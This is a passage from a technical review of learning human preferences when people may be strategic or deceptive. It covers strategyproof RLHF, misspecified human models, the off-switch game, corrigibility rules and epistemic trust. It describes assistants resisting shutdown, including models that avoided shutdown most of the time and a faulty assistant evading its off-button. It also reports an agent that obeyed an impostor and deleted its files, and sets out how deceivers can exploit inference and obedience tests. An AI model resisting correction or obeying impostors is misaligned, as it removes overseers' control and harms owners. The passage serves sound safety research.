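Chatbots tuned with RLHF also learn from many people at once, and giving a label takes almost no effort. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each annotator cares about how the finished model will behave and may label answers as if they had a different reward function. This is imitation again, since an honest person with those other preferences would give exactly the same labels.

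They found that two methods for learning from people who disagree are open to manipulation. One maximizes everyone's total reward, and the other maximizes the reward of whoever is worst off. Their example for the first method compares two answers on two measurable qualities, which could be brevity and politeness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both. Answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on politeness. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness.

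| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second annotator, honest | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total when both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| First annotator, pretending to dislike politeness | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with the pretence | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The first annotator pretends to dislike politeness, which changes the model's answer from A to B and raises the annotator's reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The pretence also works against the second method.

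One annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten honest annotators each care mildly about accuracy, and together they value an accurate answer at 1. An eleventh cares only about a different quality, which a rival answer has in a tiny amount worth 0.01 to them. Reporting this preference honestly would not change which answer wins. But the rival answer also scores very highly on a third quality that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator pretends to care about that quality as strongly as the method allows, the rival answer wins, and the group's total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all of the value in this way, however much data the method has.

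The example depends on the honest annotators having mild preferences, with each using only a tenth of the strength that the method allows. They would easily outvote the eleventh annotator if they felt as strongly about accuracy as that annotator pretends to feel about the third quality.

### The price of making honesty safe

A strategyproof method would prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to show that with *k* annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total reward in the worst case. With ten annotators, the worst-case loss is at least nine tenths of that total.

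To see where the loss comes from, suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer that the others dislike, but all share the same close second choice. The second choice is worth nearly 1 to each of them, for a total of nearly 10. If one annotator decides alone, the model gives that person's favourite, for a total of about 1. Drawing lots to choose who decides doesn't help, because every favourite has the same low total. A rule that considers only two answers fixed in advance will usually leave out the shared second choice.

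The result doesn't mean that strategyproof methods always do ten times worse with ten annotators. If all ten annotators agree, letting any one of them decide loses nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that the model can adjust each quality of its answers independently, for example by being more polite without being less brief. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each quality and takes the median, as with the thermostat. It also allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. If the method had the annotators' exact reported values, nobody could gain by lying. Because it estimates them from labels, lying could still bring a small gain, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each annotator labels.

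The bound on the method's loss of total reward has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second grows with the number of annotators but shrinks as each person provides more labels, so hiring more people without collecting more labels from each can weaken the guarantee.

The first part also depends on the median being close to the average. In the paper's proof, this is said to hold for a very broad class of preferences, but it fails when preferences are lopsided. If seven people in ten slightly dislike a quality (−0.1) and three like it a lot (+1), the average is +0.23 but the median is −0.1. However many people the model learns from, it will avoid the quality, even though the group as a whole would be better off with it.

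### A reply from August 2026

Both methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues attacked estimate how strongly different people feel. Standard RLHF is cruder because it pools all the labels without recording who gave them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pooling becomes strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, with no randomness.

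On average, pooled RLHF behaves as if it answered each question by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. A label can only move the model towards one answer or the other, so an annotator who already chooses their preferred answer every time cannot move it any further that way. If the same annotators are equally likely to label every question, the result is a random dictatorship, one of the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows.

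The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about honest labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that honest people follow the Boltzmann model, so someone with a mild preference for answer A might choose it only 73 per cent of the time. That person can exaggerate by choosing A every time, which would raise the share of labels for A by 2.7 percentage points in a pool of ten annotators. When honest labels have no randomness, someone who prefers A already chooses it every time and cannot exaggerate in this way.

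Wojtowicz and colleagues' result also assumes that the mix of comparisons is the same in use as in training, and that the model varies its answers to reproduce the annotators' disagreement. A system that always gives the answer with the highest overall score can still reward annotators for lying about their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this problem to RLHF by noting that RLHF can amount to a Borda count, in which an answer's score depends on how many others it beats.

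Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Each annotator compares every pair. A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none, so the system gives A. If the two who prefer B pretend A is the worst, A wins only 6 comparisons and B still wins 7. The system then gives B, although most annotators prefer A.

Random dictatorship has a drawback too, because it can often choose the option that is worse for the group. Suppose nine people prefer A by one point each and one person prefers B by ten points. B is better for the group by one point, but the random dictatorship chooses A nine times in ten, which is worse for the group than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses have no limit in the worst case.

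They then looked for such losses in recorded human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total in all four data sets, because none had the extreme pattern of a strongly affected minority and a nearly indifferent majority. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Because the researchers used past choices, their results show how large the losses would be under the rule, but not whether annotators would try to manipulate it.

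Another way around Gibbard's theorem is to use money. An assistant could charge each person for the loss their report causes everyone else, which makes exaggeration expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes payments that reward truthful opinions when nobody can check the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

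All of these rules are meant to get people to reveal what they want, but they don't determine whose wishes should count. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the people the model will serve, and Fickinger and colleagues count every demonstrator as a principal. If an assistant mistakes a guest for one of its principals, a strategyproof rule will only give it a more accurate idea of what the guest wants.

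## How much a wrong human model costs

An assistant's human model never describes people exactly, even when they are honest. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward, so a good approximation may not be enough. They then looked for conditions that prevent this. Those conditions are reasonable for many honest people, but a deceiver has no reason to meet them.

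### A small bias in the worst place

Hong and colleagues measured the error in a human model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to the probability the model gives it. It is zero if the model is exact, and it grows if the person often does things to which the model gives a low probability.

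The first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any human model and any record of actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the assistant's squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ represents which end of the scale they prefer. Suppose someone's θ is near 0, so they prefer low numbers, but they also have an odd weakness for numbers extremely close to 1 that the assistant's model doesn't include. The assistant sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1, which is almost the largest possible error.

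The person still fits the model closely because the range of numbers they overvalue is narrow. If the range is 10⁻¹⁵ wide and they pick from it a billion times as often as the model predicts, they pick from it less than once in a million times. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial, but the adversary is the mathematician who chooses the bias. The person isn't trying to deceive anyone and would almost never produce the misleading record by chance.

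### When a better model guarantees a better inference

Hong and colleagues then proved a more hopeful result from two assumptions. The data must single out one value of θ, and the human model must be strongly log-concave. To picture the second assumption, plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The curve has to bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*, so an action that becomes less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again later. Many natural biases satisfy this, though Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that doesn't, in which moving up is best when θ is low or high but not in between. Under these assumptions,

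average squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over the records the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations the person encounters.

The assistant chooses the value of θ with the highest score, where the score is the average log probability that the human model gives to the observed actions. With plenty of data, no model can score higher than the person's true behaviour, and the true θ scores below that limit by exactly the KL divergence. The true θ therefore scores at most that much below the assistant's choice. The score curve bends by at least *c*, so a value at distance *x* from the peak scores at least *cx*²/2 lower than the peak. If the KL divergence is small, the true θ must therefore be close to the assistant's choice.

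Such a guarantee can still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also give a limit on the divergence when the model assumes the wrong discount factor. In one of their test tasks, the person had five possible actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the model assumed 0.97 instead, their formula would allow a divergence of 500, and so a squared error of 1000/*c*. The squared error in that task could never exceed 9, so the guarantee is informative only if *c* is above 111.

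The experiments are more reassuring, because in all of them a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward. In three simulated grids, a traveller could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Some simulated travellers underestimated their chance of slipping, and others undervalued later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the assistant had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly.

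Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. They treated this program as the true human and moved the assistant's model of the human towards it in steps, starting from a near-perfect pilot. The assistant's estimate of the landing pad's position improved along the way. The model at the last step matches the program exactly by design, so the test shows only that the improvement was steady. The ten people also had no reason to fly towards the wrong place.

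### What the average leaves out

A designer who measures a small divergence in a group of honest people can't conclude that the assistant is safe with the neighbour who avoids the grass. The literal model expects the neighbour to take the pavement half the time, but the neighbour always takes it. The divergence for this neighbour is log 2, or about 0.69 per walk, so the bound allows a large error.

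A deceiver can also keep the average divergence small. Suppose the assistant watches someone on a hundred occasions, and they can cross the grass on only one of them. If they follow the model 99 times and mislead the assistant once, the average divergence is about 0.007, but the misleading walk still has its full effect on the assistant's belief. The second assumption excludes this case because it requires every action in every situation to reveal something about θ. In ordinary life, most actions reveal nothing about a particular goal, and a deceiver can save the deceit for the few that do.

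The average over records hides occasional deceit in the same way. Someone who misleads the assistant on one day in a hundred may do great damage that day while the average error stays low.

### Errors that do no harm

Some human models can be quite wrong without leading to the wrong goal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless when the assistant has unlimited data. They count an inferred reward as good enough if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. They prove that an assistant using the Boltzmann model always meets this standard if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. If several actions are tied for best, the person must take them equally often. If real behaviour breaks the rule about best actions, the guarantee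 no longer holds.

In the kitchen with β = 1, the assistant expects someone who wants soup to reach for the tomato 73 per cent of the time. If a real soup-lover does so only 55 per cent of the time, the assistant underestimates how much they want soup but still makes soup. At 45 per cent, it infers that they want a sandwich, and becomes more certain as it gets more data. A deceiver can therefore act honestly almost half the time and still get the assistant to make the wrong dish.

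The theorem also implies that a wrong β is harmless by this standard because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a wrong level of randomness only rescales the inferred reward. With only a few observations, too large a β can still make the assistant overconfident. Scale also matters when one assistant serves several people. If a flatmate's β is twice what the assistant assumes, the flatmate appears to care twice as much about everything and has twice the influence on the sum of everyone's rewards.

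Skalse and Abate proved that if an assistant assumes people behave perfectly, no error in that assumption is harmless by their standard.

### Slippery ground

The Boltzmann model loses its guarantee if it assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how the world responds to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even the smallest error of either kind can leave the assistant with a reward almost unrelated to the true one, even if no one acts deceptively.

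One of their examples is a grid with slippery ground. A person who tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The assistant thinks the ground is firm. To put numbers on the example, suppose the person loses 1 point by moving straight right and gains 2 points from either diagonal move. Trying to go right is then worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 point on average, so the person does it often. The assistant concludes that moving straight right is worth 1 point. If the assistant doesn't slip, it will go straight right on the person's behalf and lose them 1 point with every step.

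In this example, the assistant is very wrong about how slippery the ground is. If the person slips only one time in a hundred, the same reversal happens only if each slip is worth 199, since 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. The theorem allows such strange rewards, but few people have them. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance may restore part of the guarantee, as long as the true reward isn't one of them.

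This helps explain how their result and the bound that Hong and colleagues proved can both be true. The assistant in Hong and colleagues' tests had to infer only a single number, so it could not infer a reward that assigns 199 points to a slip. Skalse and Abate object that real data seldom single out one reward, and that two values of θ can be close even when they represent completely opposite preferences. For example, someone who values soup 0.01 more than a sandwich has nearly the same θ as someone who values the sandwich 0.01 more. Skalse and Abate's measure does not include how strongly people feel, so confusing these two people counts as the largest possible error, although neither would lose much by it.

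Two papers from 2026 give positive results under narrower assumptions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* considers an assistant that learns from people's comparisons but has an inexact model of a partly hidden world. The bias this causes shrinks with the square root of the error in the assistant's beliefs about that world, so cutting the error to a quarter halves the bias. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an assistant can learn nearly as well from people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, as long as their behaviour fits some reward close to the true one. This condition can fail when a person imitates someone else's preferences, because they can choose to act on a reward far from their true one.

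### Assuming that people are rational

Wrongly treating a biased person as rational can do more damage than the bias itself. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with several kinds of bias in small random tasks, then gave their behaviour to two assistants. One knew the person's exact bias, and the other used the Boltzmann model with β = 10. The choice of assistant affected the results much more than the kind of bias did. The assistant using the Boltzmann model would sometimes have done better to ignore the person and keep its starting belief.

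For example, one grid has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to the small reward because they don't notice the larger one. The Boltzmann model can explain this choice only if the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

If the better trip is worth 1 more and β is 5, a single trip to the nearby reward moves the assistant from even odds to near certainty, as one tomato did in the kitchen example, but here the assistant becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer. A deceiver who wanted to hide the value of the distant reward would make the same trip.

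An assistant that knows about a person's bias can learn more from that person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers changing lanes, each with one of four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function was, so the assistant learned almost nothing from them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same, except that those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching the three-step drivers gave the assistant about as much information as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

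In many of the simulations, an assistant that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. But a designer can't separate a person's goals from their biases using behaviour alone, so they need other evidence of which bias to assume.

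### Options the person never had

The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper bag with more peanuts is on the same shelf. An assistant that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

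In the worst case, the assistant infers the opposite of what the person wants. This can happen when the person's choice was the best of a few bad options, but the assistant thinks it was the worst of several better ones. Suppose someone who hates lava knows of only two routes, which cross three and four squares of it. They take the first. The assistant thinks they chose among routes that cross three squares, one square and none. It starts with even odds on whether the person loses or gains 1 point per square of lava, and it assumes β = 1. After watching the trip, its belief that the person dislikes lava is

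0.035 / (0.035 + 0.844) = 0.04

where 0.035 and 0.844 are the probabilities that someone who dislikes or likes lava would choose the three-square route from the assistant's list.

If the assistant also includes the four-square route in its list, its belief is 0.12. That is still badly wrong, but the assistant can take into account that the person avoided something worse. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming that people have many options. In their simulations, this helped slightly on average when the person's real options included the best one.

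In 24 random cases for each type of error, the type that can reverse the assistant's conclusion caused an average loss of 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar types. Its median loss was zero and its largest was 24.7, so the high average came from a few large losses. These figures describe options chosen at random, which is not how a deceiver would choose them.

The neighbour could cause this kind of error without demonstrating anything. Suppose the neighbour turns on a sprinkler whenever the owner goes out, and the assistant doesn't realize that people avoid sprinklers. The owner takes the pavement every time to stay dry, but the assistant treats each walk as a free choice between pavement and grass. After two walks, the literal assistant from the earlier example stops crossing the grass.

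Freedman and colleagues' analysis leaves out cases where a person does something the assistant thought was impossible. In those cases, the assistant has clear evidence that its model is wrong and can fall back on some safe behaviour. A careful deceiver would avoid giving it that evidence.

### Learning the human model from people

A designer can learn the human model from recordings instead of assuming a formula. For AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people. The person built alone in half of the sessions and had help from an experienced player in the other half. Programs that only imitated the recordings built too slowly, because small mistakes accumulated. After ten minutes, the one that best predicted people's moves had finished 41 per cent of a house, while people had finished 80 per cent. The researchers then combined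 imitation with planning, so the program looked ahead for useful moves but favoured those a person would make. This version finished 75 per cent.

To see what happens when users depart from the model, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate assistant with each of eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with rational or nearly rational builders did worst, and those trained with the planning imitators did best overall. The researchers chose one of these best performers for a study with 16 people, who needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that the method works well in experiments but has not been proven to play optimally.

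Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. A vandal could use the same behaviour to make the assistant take down a good wall. The participants had no reason to try this, since the researchers had assigned each of them a house to build. The recordings also came from people with assigned houses, so they contain no examples of someone hiding a goal.

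Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to chatbots by having a language model play the user, possibly after further training on real conversations. The assistant would encounter deception in training only if the simulated users sometimes deceived it.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit human model. Their training data paired examples of behaviour with the true reward behind each one. The network learned from very poor demonstrations of simulated robot tasks about as well as those demonstrations allowed. They also proved that, with enough data, the method makes the best possible use of any behaviour, however irrational, provided the behaviour follows the same pattern in use as in training. A person who studies the finished assistant and then changes how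 they act breaks this condition, even if the training data included other deceivers.

A rough model of people's motives can still be better than none. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers annotators who may skip the work of checking an AI system's answers. It proposes a scheme of bonuses and audits based on assumptions about what the annotators value and how much they mind the effort. In tests with survey data on approval of Joe Biden, the scheme gave more precise estimates than methods that ignored incentives, even when those assumptions were wrong. But these annotators only wanted to save effort and had no stake in what the estimate turned out to be.

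## Deferring to a person who may not be a rational principal

An owner whose assistant has learned the wrong goal can still tell it to stop. This protects the owner only if the assistant obeys, and whether it obeys can depend on the same model of the person that led it to the wrong goal.

### The value of asking first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an assistant has reason to let a person switch it off. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U. The assistant doesn't, and it has three choices:

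- take the action, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the assistant off.

The value of deferring is the difference between what the assistant expects from waiting and the best it can do alone:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E stands for the average over the assistant's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

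Suppose the action's value, U, is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Taking the action is then worth 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. A rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Δ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options, is therefore 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the person is rational, because the assistant learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch whatever the action was worth, the assistant would learn nothing from it and would do at least as well without the switch.

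The proof assumes that the person knows everything relevant. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later work found that an assistant with private information may resist shutdown even if it has the right goal.

Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *q*. Waiting is worth

1/2 × (1 − q) − 1/2 × q = 1/2 − q

so deferring stops paying when *q* reaches 1/2 and the person's answer is no better than a coin toss.

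The limit is lower if the assistant is more confident. If it believes the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 1/2, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − q. The value of deferring is then

Δ = 1 − p − q

The assistant therefore defers only if it thinks the person makes mistakes less often than it would by acting alone. At *p* = 0.9, it does not defer to anyone who errs more than one time in ten. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 errs 27 per cent of the time in this example, so the assistant would defer to them if it were undecided but not if it were 90 per cent confident.

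An assistant should sometimes act without deferring to the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also warn designers against making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants just so that it will defer, because that makes it less useful.

### When the person wants the opposite

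Unlike someone who merely makes mistakes, a person whose interests are opposed to the principal's allows the action when it is worth −1 to the principal and stops it when it is worth +1. Waiting for this person's decision is worth −1/2 to the principal, who would be better off if the assistant acted alone or switched itself off. But an assistant that mistakes the person for a rational principal expects to gain 1/2 by waiting, so it waits every time.

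A person can do harm without being completely opposed to the owner. The neighbour who wants the grass left alone says no whether or not crossing it is allowed. In the earlier example, crossing was worth 3 points to the owner if it was allowed and −1 if it wasn't, so at even odds the assistant could expect to gain 1 point by crossing without asking. If it asks the neighbour and obeys, it gains nothing, although it expected to gain 1.5 points by asking a rational principal.

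Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that error and opposition are mathematically the same in this game. A person who errs with probability *q* makes the same choices as someone who shares the principal's interests with probability 1 − q and has exactly opposite interests with probability *q*. They also found that the assistant needs only five numbers to decide whether to ask. Let P be the probability that the action is good, G the average gain if it is, L the average loss if it isn't, and r₊ and r₋ the probabilities that the person decides correctly in each case. Waiting is then worth

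P × r₊ × G − (1 − P) × (1 − r₋) × L

(The printed theorem has r₋ where the proof correctly has 1 − r₋.)

The formula uses average gains and losses, so it holds only if the person's mistakes don't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose nine in ten bad actions lose the principal 1 point and the tenth loses 100. If a careless person allows one bad action in ten at random, the principal loses an average of 1.09 points per bad action. If a hostile person allows only the worst tenth, the error rate is the same but the average loss is 10 points. The Boltzmann model instead assumes that people are least likely to err when the most is at stake.

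### Ignoring a bad order or losing a safeguard

When Δ is negative, the assistant acts or switches itself off without asking. It is right to ignore a toddler or a hostile guest if its beliefs are accurate, but the owner loses a safeguard if they are wrong.

Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that an action is good and thinks the owner errs one time in five. It acts alone because it expects that to be worth 0.8, and asking the owner to be worth 0.7. But suppose someone has misled it, and in fact the action has a 10 per cent chance of being good and the owner errs one time in twenty. Acting alone is then worth −0.8, while asking would have been worth 0.05.

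Deception can therefore also remove the means of correcting it. After seeing the neighbour take the pavement twice, the literal assistant believes with probability 1/5 that the grass is allowed. If it thinks the owner errs one time in twenty, asking the owner is worth

0.2 × 0.95 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.53

so it asks, and the owner can say yes. The pedagogic assistant that expects a perfect teacher is certain after one walk that the grass is forbidden. For this assistant, asking is worth −0.05, because the only thing the owner could do is wrongly say yes. It stays on the pavement without asking. The quick corrections that Lazarski and Fisac value in pedagogic assistants don't help here, because they work only on goals that the assistant still considers possible.

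### Obedience under a wrong model

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a setting in which a person gives an assistant an order at every step (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017). The assistant infers θ from the orders and then decides whether to follow the latest one. With a correct model, the best such assistant does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person is rational. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. The less rational the person is, the more the assistant can eventually gain by overruling them, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

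A wrong model can turn this advantage into a loss. Suppose an assistant's model can represent people liking or disliking milk and sugar, but not preferring a moderate amount. Its owner can order coffee with no milk or sugar, a little of both, or a lot of both. No value of θ in the model makes "a little of both" the single best choice, so the assistant overrules that order no matter how often the owner repeats it.

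In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave assistants too few or too many features, the qualities that a person might care about. Assistants with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an assistant that always obeyed. Assistants with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of too many features and too much obedience. Hadfield-Menell adds in his thesis that an assistant with missing features never entirely stops making mistakes, however long it learns.

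They also proposed a test for missing features. The assistant obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action using the value of θ that best explains that order alone. If it often would have chosen differently, the model is probably missing a feature, and the assistant obeys every order from then on. In simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were missing.

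The test protects an honest owner, but an intruder can exploit it in two ways. The intruder can pass it by consistently imitating someone with other preferences, because each order is best for some value of θ. The intruder can also fail it by giving ten orders that the model can't explain, such as ten coffees with a little of both, and the assistant then obeys whatever the intruder says.

### A wrong sign in the reward function

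*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on the assistant's reasoning, because people need the switch most when that reasoning is faulty.

In Carey's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is always worth 1 point. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, so it earns 2 points if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. One assistant in ten has a programming error that changes the minus sign to a plus. This assistant calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 points, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. θ is 1 in half of these cases, or 5 per cent of all cases, so the error loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points on average. The other 95 per cent of cases can contribute at most 1.9 points, so using the assistant loses points on average.

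Adding an ordinary shutdown order doesn't help. The faulty assistant learns about θ from the person's orders, but the more certain it becomes that θ is 1, the better the risky action looks to it. The theorems about deference don't apply because they assume the assistant knows how reward depends on θ.

Carey then supposed that designers make the assistant shut down automatically when ordered to. The person can now order the safe action and press the button if the assistant starts the risky one, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if the assistant can avoid situations where the button works, the faulty version does so. Designers might reward the assistant for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working assistant shut down and earn no points. If the reward only matches what the assistant expected to earn by continuing, it will avoid the button for even the slightest advantage.

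The test that Milli and colleagues proposed can also miss an error of this sort. Carey describes an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and never corrects itself.

A designer could include the possibility of such errors in the assistant's beliefs, but Carey answers that the assistant would then have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which is far too much to compute. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* also objects that an assistant that defers only because people know more about its goal may prefer to learn what they know and then stop deferring. In the formula Δ = 1 − p − q, this happens as *p* approaches 1. This does no harm if the assistant has learned the right goal, but the assistant will also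 stop deferring if it is equally confident in a wrong one.

### Deference as a rule

Designers can instead require the assistant to defer regardless of what it thinks of the person. Carey suggested a small, separately checked module that shuts the system down on command, in an assistant that has no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into the assistant's values and proves that this is enough to make it defer in a version of the off-switch game, even if it is certain about what people want.

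Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out what a rule of obedience has to include. They proved that an assistant does no harm on average, compared with a neutral outcome of 0, under three conditions:

- the assistant shuts down whenever the person asks;
- the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, given what they know, and the assistant doesn't interfere with their ability to judge this;
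- shutting down does no harm on average, which rules out an assistant that makes itself indispensable.

The second condition depends on the person as well as the assistant, and Carey and Everitt stress that an assistant can be safe in this sense only with a particular person. But the condition still holds if that person stops the assistant too often. A neighbour who always says "stop" deprives the owner of the assistant's help but can't push the average result below zero, whereas someone who lets harmful actions continue can. A designer could therefore have the assistant accept "stop" from almost anyone but "go ahead" only from its owner.

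This works only if stopping is harmless, which it isn't for a car on a motorway. It also requires the assistant to distinguish an order to stop from other orders. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an AI agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges.

Assistants can also defer too little. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which language models working through maths problems learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the thirteen models avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. In a follow-up with three models, clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance, so some of it may have come from confusion about what the researchers wanted.

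A rule of obedience also has to specify whose orders count. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out such a rule for its Claude models. A model may object to an order and refuse to take part in work it finds abhorrent, but it must not lie or sabotage anything to prevent its legitimate overseers from stopping it. Anthropic wants the model to follow this rule whether or not it accepts the reasons for it. The rule doesn't cover orders from someone who has stolen the model or from staff who bypass the company's official procedures.

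The exception guards against thieves, but it means the assistant must again judge people, this time to decide who is legitimate, often from evidence that an impostor can fake. An intruder can imitate the owner or persuade the assistant that the real owner is the intruder, in which case the assistant will resist the owner's attempts to correct it.

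## Inferring whether the demonstrator is helping

An assistant that treats every action as evidence only about the goal θ cannot conclude that someone is misleading it. To detect deception, it needs beliefs about the person as well as θ, and it has to update both from the same actions. Psychologists have built models of this kind to explain how children decide whom to believe, and engineers have built simpler ones for robots.

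### Adding motive to Bayes' rule

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled a child who hears someone name an unfamiliar object. The child doesn't know the right name, whether the speaker knows it, or whether the speaker wants to help. Let θ be the correct label and *a* the label the speaker gives. Let *k* be 1 if the speaker is knowledgeable and 0 if not, and let *h* be 1 if the speaker is trying to help and −1 if they are trying to mislead. After hearing the label, the child believes

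P(θ, k, h | a) ∝ P(a | θ, k, h) × P(θ) × P(k) × P(h)

This still uses Bayes' rule, but each candidate explanation combines a truth, a level of knowledge and an intent. An assistant can use the same rule with θ as the reward parameter and *a* as a human action.

The term P(a | θ, k, h) takes two steps to work out. A knowledgeable speaker believes the truth, while an ignorant one believes one of the possible labels at random. The speaker then chooses what to say on the basis of that belief, *x*:

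P(a | x, h) ∝ P(x | a, h)^h

The exponent *h* works like the helpfulness exponent α, but takes only the values 1 and −1. A helpful speaker favours labels that would lead the child to share their belief, and an unhelpful one favours labels that wouldn't. The child can't see *x*, so they average over everything the speaker might believe.

*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) uses a simpler version in which a helpful speaker says what they believe and an unhelpful one picks one of the other labels at random. Suppose there are four possible labels and a child hears the speaker call a ball a shoe. The child knows it is a ball, and had initially assigned a probability of 0.6 to the speaker being knowledgeable and 0.6 to the speaker being helpful.

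| Speaker | Probability before | Chance of a wrong label | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 0.24 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Ignorant and helpful | 0.24 | 3/4 | 0.33 |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 0.16 | 3/4 | 0.22 |

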